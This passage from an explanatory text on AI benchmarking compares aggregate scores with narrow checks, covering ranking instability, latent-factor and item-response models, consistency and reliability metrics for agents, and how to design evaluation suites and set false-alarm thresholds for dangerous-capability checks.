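Benchmarks may also agree because the models differ so much in strength. In this study, the smallest had 1.5 billion parameters and the largest had 72 billion, and almost any reasonable test would rank the largest above the smallest. Agreement is more convincing when the models are of similar strength and the tests have different formats, sources and authors. The evaluator also needs discriminant evidence, because a test of social reasoning that agrees as well with arithmetic tests as with other social reasoning tests may mostly measure general ability.

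### Teams that use no benchmark

Many people who deploy AI agents don't use a benchmark. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams whose agents were serving real users, six of them in pilot projects. Fifteen teams had no set of tasks with expected answers and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring of the agent at work, and A/B tests, which give different users different versions of the agent.

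The other five teams built their own benchmarks. One wrote its benchmark from scratch with experts, and four adapted material they already had, such as logs and customer support requests. Teams in several fields started with a small set of questions and trusted answers, then added cases from real use once an expert had reviewed them.

The teams interviewed had practical reasons for not having a benchmark. Regulated fields such as health insurance have little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Another team gave each client different tools and localised conversations, so a standard test would not have suited any of them well. Feedback can also be very slow, because an insurance agent's mistake may become apparent only when somebody loses money or a patient's approval arrives late.

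The study doesn't show that teams without benchmarks do just as well, because all 20 teams had got as far as using their agents. The sample leaves out teams that failed, perhaps because of poor testing. Pan and colleagues also found many participants through their own contacts, mostly in the Americas, and don't present the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Most of these agents also worked under close supervision. In a separate survey of people with deployed agents, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. If an employee checks every result, user feedback may be enough to choose between two versions, but it would be a poor way to find a rare but serious mistake or to decide whether the agent can work without the employee. A team whose staff check results can start a benchmark from the cases they have corrected, although it should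 add some ordinary ones so that the score doesn't depend entirely on the old agent's mistakes.

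## Narrow checks or a broad aggregate score

Evaluators who test several capabilities have to decide how to report the results. They can report narrow checks separately, each covering one tightly defined capability, or calculate a single aggregate score that combines results across many tasks or benchmarks. The difference is one of degree, because even a narrow check averages over its items. The choice matters most when a model does much better on some tasks than on others.

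### The case for one number

Wei considers a single score essential. One number is easy to understand, remember and compare. He calls the first version of HELM, Stanford's large collection of tasks, a great effort, but thinks it had far too many metrics and subsets. An average score would have made HELM easier to quote. Wei's main problem with BIG-Bench was how much work it took to run, which an average score wouldn't have solved.

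Wei judges a benchmark's success largely by its adoption, which favors benchmarks that are easy to quote. But people who build models do need a simple target, because a team comparing 200 training runs can't weigh 30 separate scores for each.

Averaging also reduces noise, because the aggregate score is based on more items than any of its parts. Suppose a benchmark has ten subjects with 100 items each. If the next version of a model gains four points in law and loses four in history, chance could easily explain both changes.

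Kearns (2025) similarly argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that many imperfect tests of mathematical reasoning, taken together, should give a better estimate than any one of them. This works only if the tests don't all share the same faults.

A broad average can also track progress after some of its tests have become too easy, because those tests can be replaced. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index of nine evaluations in four groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general. It also lists 14 "legacy" evaluations, including MMLU-Pro and MATH-500. As with replacing items, comparing the index's values before and after tests are replaced requires running some models on both versions.

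### The case against

In 2021, Raji, Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark can measure general ability. The title refers to a Sesame Street children's book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, though a door labelled "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues think benchmarks of "language understanding" or "visual understanding" have the same problem. Every benchmark is a finite set of items that somebody collected in a particular context, so its score can't represent an ability that holds in every context.

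They don't deny that such benchmarks are useful. Benchmarks began as an aid to buying computers. Reports first published in 1962 compared how machines performed on specific tasks, so buyers didn't have to weigh every feature separately. Buyers could use these comparisons to choose a machine without a theory of general computing ability.

The argument is a good reason to avoid the label "general ability", but it doesn't rule out averaging. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so it supports a broader claim than a test of one subject would. Evaluators have to limit the claim to those subjects or explain why they are typical of others.

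A more practical objection is that a single score doesn't show where a model is weak. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper that researchers need results for individual items, both to diagnose failures and to validate the benchmark. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, GPT-6 Astra leads overall but is the outright leader in only 11 of the 21 abilities tested and ties for first in another three. For the other seven, a buyer would do better with a different model. Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models tested had failed the same 16% of items in all three runs. For counting, the share was 62%. A developer would learn much more from the counting figure than from the overall score, because it identifies something to work on.

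### How an average treats uneven results

Suppose an office tests two models on three jobs, and each score is the percentage of cases handled correctly.

| | Drafting letters | Summarising reports | Checking legal deadlines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If staff will check the deadlines, model A is the better choice. If the model has to do all three jobs unsupervised, the office might reject both, because model A would get most deadlines wrong and model B would get almost a third wrong. The averages can't help with any of these decisions because they are identical.

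The weights can also determine which model wins. Suppose model C scores 90 on coding and 50 on translation, while model D scores 65 and 70. With equal weights, model C wins 70 to 67.5. If translation counts twice, model D wins 68.3 to 63.3. Model C stays ahead as long as translation has less than five ninths of the total weight. Benchmark developers can change the weights by accident, for example by adding a second translation task because the data were easy to get.

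Even with equal weights, some tasks influence the ranking more than others. If models score between 88 and 92 on one task and between 20 and 80 on another, the second task will almost entirely determine the ranking. Evaluators can rescale the scores to give both tasks the same spread, but that magnifies the small differences on the first task, which may be mostly noise.

### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

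Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a benchmark to an election in which the tasks vote on the models. Some benchmarks average each model's scores across tasks. Others, including HELM, use only the models' order on each task and rank the models by how often they beat one another.

Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting from around 1950, applies to benchmarks that combine rankings. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule for combining the rankings can always meet these conditions:

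- No single task determines the result by itself.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the benchmark.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, so adding a third model can't change it.

Counting wins violates the last condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, nine tasks rank models A, B and C, and then somebody adds model D.

| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after adding D |
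|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Without D, A and B tie for first place with 10 wins each, and C has 7. D loses to B on all nine tasks but to A on only six, so adding D puts B ahead of A by 19 wins to 16. (The paper gives A 17 wins, but the order is the same.) Adding D doesn't change whether A or B does better on any task.

Averaged scores don't have this problem, but they depend on how the tasks are weighted. To measure how much, Zhang and Hardt calculated the effect of replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. On a yes/no task, models that score 90% and 60% would score about 70% and 55% if half the answer key were random. Their order stays the same but the gap is half as large, so the task has half as much influence on the average. Zhang and Hardt then searched for the combination of these replacements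 that would change the overall ranking most.

The more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more the overall ranking could change. Across the benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between the two was 0.96. The worst mixture reversed the order of 12% of model pairs on SuperGLUE, whose tasks are fairly similar, and 54% on the more varied Open LLM Leaderboard.

These are worst cases, and the search could make almost all of a task's answers random, which nearly removes the task. When the search had to leave at least half of every task intact, the worst mixture on the Open LLM Leaderboard reversed 13% of pairs, although one of the 100 models still moved about 45 places. For benchmarks that count wins, Zhang and Hardt looked for the set of weaker models that would most change the order of the leading ones. The correlation with disagreement was weaker there, at 0.61, but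 on more than half of the 11 benchmarks, a leading model could move by at least half the length of the ranking.

Choosing similar tasks would make the ranking more stable, but it would support only a narrow claim. It is better to keep the varied tasks and recalculate the ranking with several reasonable sets of weights. If model C beats model D under all of them, the choice of weights hardly matters. If the winner changes, readers need the separate scores. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) similarly recommends, for another scoring choice, that evaluators publish both rankings, calculated on the same models and items.

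### Whether one capability explains most of the scores

Defenders of a single number can reply that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Kearns describes a 2023 study of 29 models in which the average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and a 2024 study of 591 models in which it was 0.73. If the correlations are this high, an average is more than an arbitrary mixture, and someone who knows a model's average can reasonably guess its score on a new test.

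The guess will often be wrong, though. A correlation of 0.73 means one score accounts for about 53% of the variation in the other, and a correlation of 0.56 means only 31%. Correlations are also higher when the models differ a lot in strength, and the 2023 sample ranged from 410 million to 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A buyer usually chooses among a few strong models, and specific strengths matter more in that choice.

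Researchers use latent-factor models to estimate a capability that several scores have in common. The simplest version assumes that, for each test,

score = loading × capability + error.

The scores and the capability are on a standardised scale, and the loading measures how strongly the test reflects the capability. If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 and nothing else in common, their scores should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Researchers start with the correlations they observe and look for the loadings that best reproduce them. They can also include several capabilities and let each test reflect more than one.

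The 2023 study found three capabilities, labelled language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, but its statistical model fitted the data worse than social scientists would normally accept. The 2024 study found no acceptable fit when it divided the tests according to a theory of human intelligence, so it used one general factor and one for knowledge and reading or writing. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

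The general factor summarizes correlations, and nobody has shown that it corresponds to one mechanism inside a language model. Developers often improve many skills at once by training a larger model on more data, which would produce a general factor even if the skills had little else in common. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* cites a finding by Ren and colleagues that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A strong correlation with general capability can therefore indicate that a test isn't measuring what its name suggests.

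Narrow checks also need discriminant evidence. In Kearns's example, if results on mathematics tests agree no better with one another than with results on a geography quiz, there is little reason to report mathematics separately.

### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

A simple average understates the capability of models tested on harder benchmarks, and few models have been tested on every benchmark. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index deals with this by applying item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of individual questions. It estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The slope describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

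Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 2, and both have a slope of 1, so the formula is the same as for single items. A model with a capability of 1 should score 73% on the easy benchmark, and a model with a capability of 3 should score 73% on the hard one. The scores are equal, but the second model is two units higher on the index.

The index can estimate the relative difficulty of two benchmarks only if some models were tested on both, or if a chain of other benchmarks connects them. With these connections, it can cover many years of progress, even after the early benchmarks saturate. But it assumes that one number describes each model. If a developer publishes only coding results for a model that is unusually good at coding, the index will overestimate the model's ability at everything else.

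Kearns addresses two other problems with capability estimates. Latent-factor models account for measurement error but not for a language model's size, so the capability they estimate may largely reflect size. The main alternative, which other researchers introduced in 2024, reduces many benchmark scores to a few numbers and uses them to predict new results. This method accounts for size but treats errors in the scores as real information, so it may fit the original benchmarks very well but predict results on others badly.

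Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. In it, model size influences capabilities, which in turn influence scores, with some measurement error. Kearns compared it with both alternatives on a large sample of Open LLM Leaderboard results. It did better than the latent-factor model on measures of fit that penalise complexity, and it removed a dominant factor that seemed to represent size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the alternative from 2024.

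Predicting results on unfamiliar benchmarks is good evidence for the method, because a method could fit the original data closely and still predict these results badly. But all the results come from one leaderboard, and many commercial developers don't publish the size of their models. Size may also be less of a problem than Kearns suggests, since it explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor in the 2024 study of 591 models. Removing the influence of size is useful to a scientist who wants to know whether reasoning and knowledge are separate capabilities. It matters less to a buyer, who benefits from better performance even when it comes from a model's size.

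### Averages over repeated attempts

An average can also hide how consistently a model succeeds at one kind of task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this consistency in 18 models, using 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. In one question, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front that have no steam rising from them.

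The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. All five succeeded at least once in every group, so they could answer each kind of question, but not consistently. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

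Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. The single-try score and the consistency score are therefore compatible, but they measure different things, and the consistency score is more useful to a company that wants to process invoices without supervision.

These figures overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from an original question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results for text questions are more useful to someone who needs a model only for text.

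For agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy. They divide reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks a rule and how much harm that does). For consistency of outcomes, they calculate the following for each task and then average over tasks:

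consistency = (2 × success rate − 1)².

Suppose one agent always solves the same seven of ten tasks and fails the other three, while another has a 70% chance of solving each task on every attempt. Both are 70% accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of 0.16. Princeton University researchers, including Rabanser and Kapoor, explained to NIST that this difference matters in practice because an office can give the first agent's three problem tasks to a person, but can't tell in advance when the second agent will fail. Consistency doesn't replace accuracy, since an agent that fails every task also scores 1.

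Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score, but they average only consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave out safety because an average hides rare disasters. Suppose an agent scores 0.70 on each of those three and causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of runs. Its safety score is 0.99, so including safety would raise its average to 0.77. They instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so good results elsewhere can't make up for poor safety.

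Princeton researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They described an earlier version of these findings, based on 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025, as preliminary, and current models may be more reliable. They also found that agents often coped well when software failed but could do worse when an instruction was reworded. An average robustness score would hide that difference. The researchers told NIST that 90% accuracy may be good enough for an agent whose work a person checks, but not for one that works alone.

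### Designing a suite

An evaluation suite is a set of evaluations assembled to inform one decision. Gekker and colleagues discuss four aspects of its design: coverage, overlap, difficulty and how to combine the scores.

Good coverage means varying whatever could affect a model's performance. A suite that tests whether models can find security flaws should include different kinds of flaw, programming languages and attack settings, because models may improve at some of these much faster than at others. No suite can include every flaw, so designers must choose between covering one area thoroughly and sampling several more lightly. If the evaluation will inform a decision about attacks on banks, for instance, it would make sense to test the kinds of software banks use in detail and other software briefly.

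Overlap means testing the same skill in more than one way. Every evaluation involves assumptions about how a model will approach the task, so a capable model may fail for an irrelevant reason and a weak one may pass by luck. If a model finds a flaw in one program but misses the same kind of flaw in four others, evaluators should suspect luck or a fault in one of the tests. Overlap also gives a skill more weight in an average, so evaluators should combine the scores from overlapping tests into one score before calculating the overall average.

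Mixing difficulty levels gives evaluators some warning that a model is approaching a threshold. Gekker and colleagues also warn against relying on one excellent evaluation, which rarely supports a firm conclusion, or on many poor ones, which are usually no better.

Combining the scores is difficult, and Irregular says that whether success on 5% of tasks is dangerous depends on the threat model. A 5% success rate would be very useful to an attacker who can automatically try thousands of email accounts, but nearly useless to a burglar whose first failure sets off an alarm. The combined result also has to make sense to the suite's users, who may not be experts in the subject.

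### Combining rules and false alarms

A suite might have 20 checks, each for a different dangerous capability. If a model scores 80% on one and 0% on the other 19, it may be able to do something very harmful, even though its mean score of 4% sounds safe. If any one of the capabilities is enough to cause unacceptable harm, crossing the threshold on any single check should trigger action.

The opposite rule suits a threat that requires several capabilities together. If a fraud works only when the model can speak the victim's language, win their trust and hold many conversations at once, evaluators might act only when the model can do all three. They should first make sure that a criminal couldn't supply a missing skill, because a model that lacks only the language is still dangerous if the criminal can easily hire someone who speaks it.

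Acting on any single result has a cost, because every extra check is another opportunity for a false alarm, meaning a result above the threshold from a model that is really below it. If each of n independent checks has a false-alarm rate of 5%,

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false alarm | Rate per check that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
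| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.26% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.10% |

With 20 checks, a harmless model is more likely than not to set off at least one alarm. The true chance is somewhat lower if the checks tend to give false alarms together, for example because they share a faulty grader. Evaluators can require stronger evidence for each alarm, as in the last column, but with the same number of items they will then miss dangerous models more often.

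Retesting is often a better solution. Evaluators can repeat any check that sets off an alarm, using new items, and act only if the model crosses the threshold again. The false-alarm rate for each check then falls to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or about 5% for all 20. But if a single test detects a dangerous capability 90% of the time, two in a row will detect it only 81% of the time. That loss may be unacceptable when a miss could lead to a disaster. In that case, evaluators could respond to the first alarm with a minor, reversible step, such as delaying the release by a week, and save more drastic measures for a confirmed result.

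### Which form suits which use

An aggregate score is usually the best main result to report in research that tracks models' progress. Researchers mostly want to know whether models are improving and how fast, and they can tolerate some uncertainty about which skills are responsible. They should keep the score's components and weights as stable as possible. Publishing the results for individual items takes little effort and lets others recalculate the score with different weights.

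Someone choosing a model should start with separate scores and, if a total would help, weight them by the work they need done. If 70% of a company's work is coding and 30% is translation, model C from the earlier example beats model D by 78 to 66.5. If the proportions are reversed, model D wins by 68.5 to 62. Some requirements should be minimums, because writing good code doesn't make up for translating a contract too inaccurately to use. With separate scores, the company might also notice that it can use both models. Sending the coding to model C and the translation to model D would give it scores of 90 and 70, a combination neither model achieves alone.

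Decisions about safety thresholds need narrow checks, each tied to a particular threat and reported separately, and a rule for combining the results that everyone has agreed on beforehand. An aggregate score can still help decide when to run these checks. If a new model scores far above every model the developer has already tested, the developer should repeat the full set, even if the previous model passed every check comfortably. A small rise in the score is a much weaker reason to skip the checks, because the model may have improved a great deal at one dangerous task and hardly at all at the rest.
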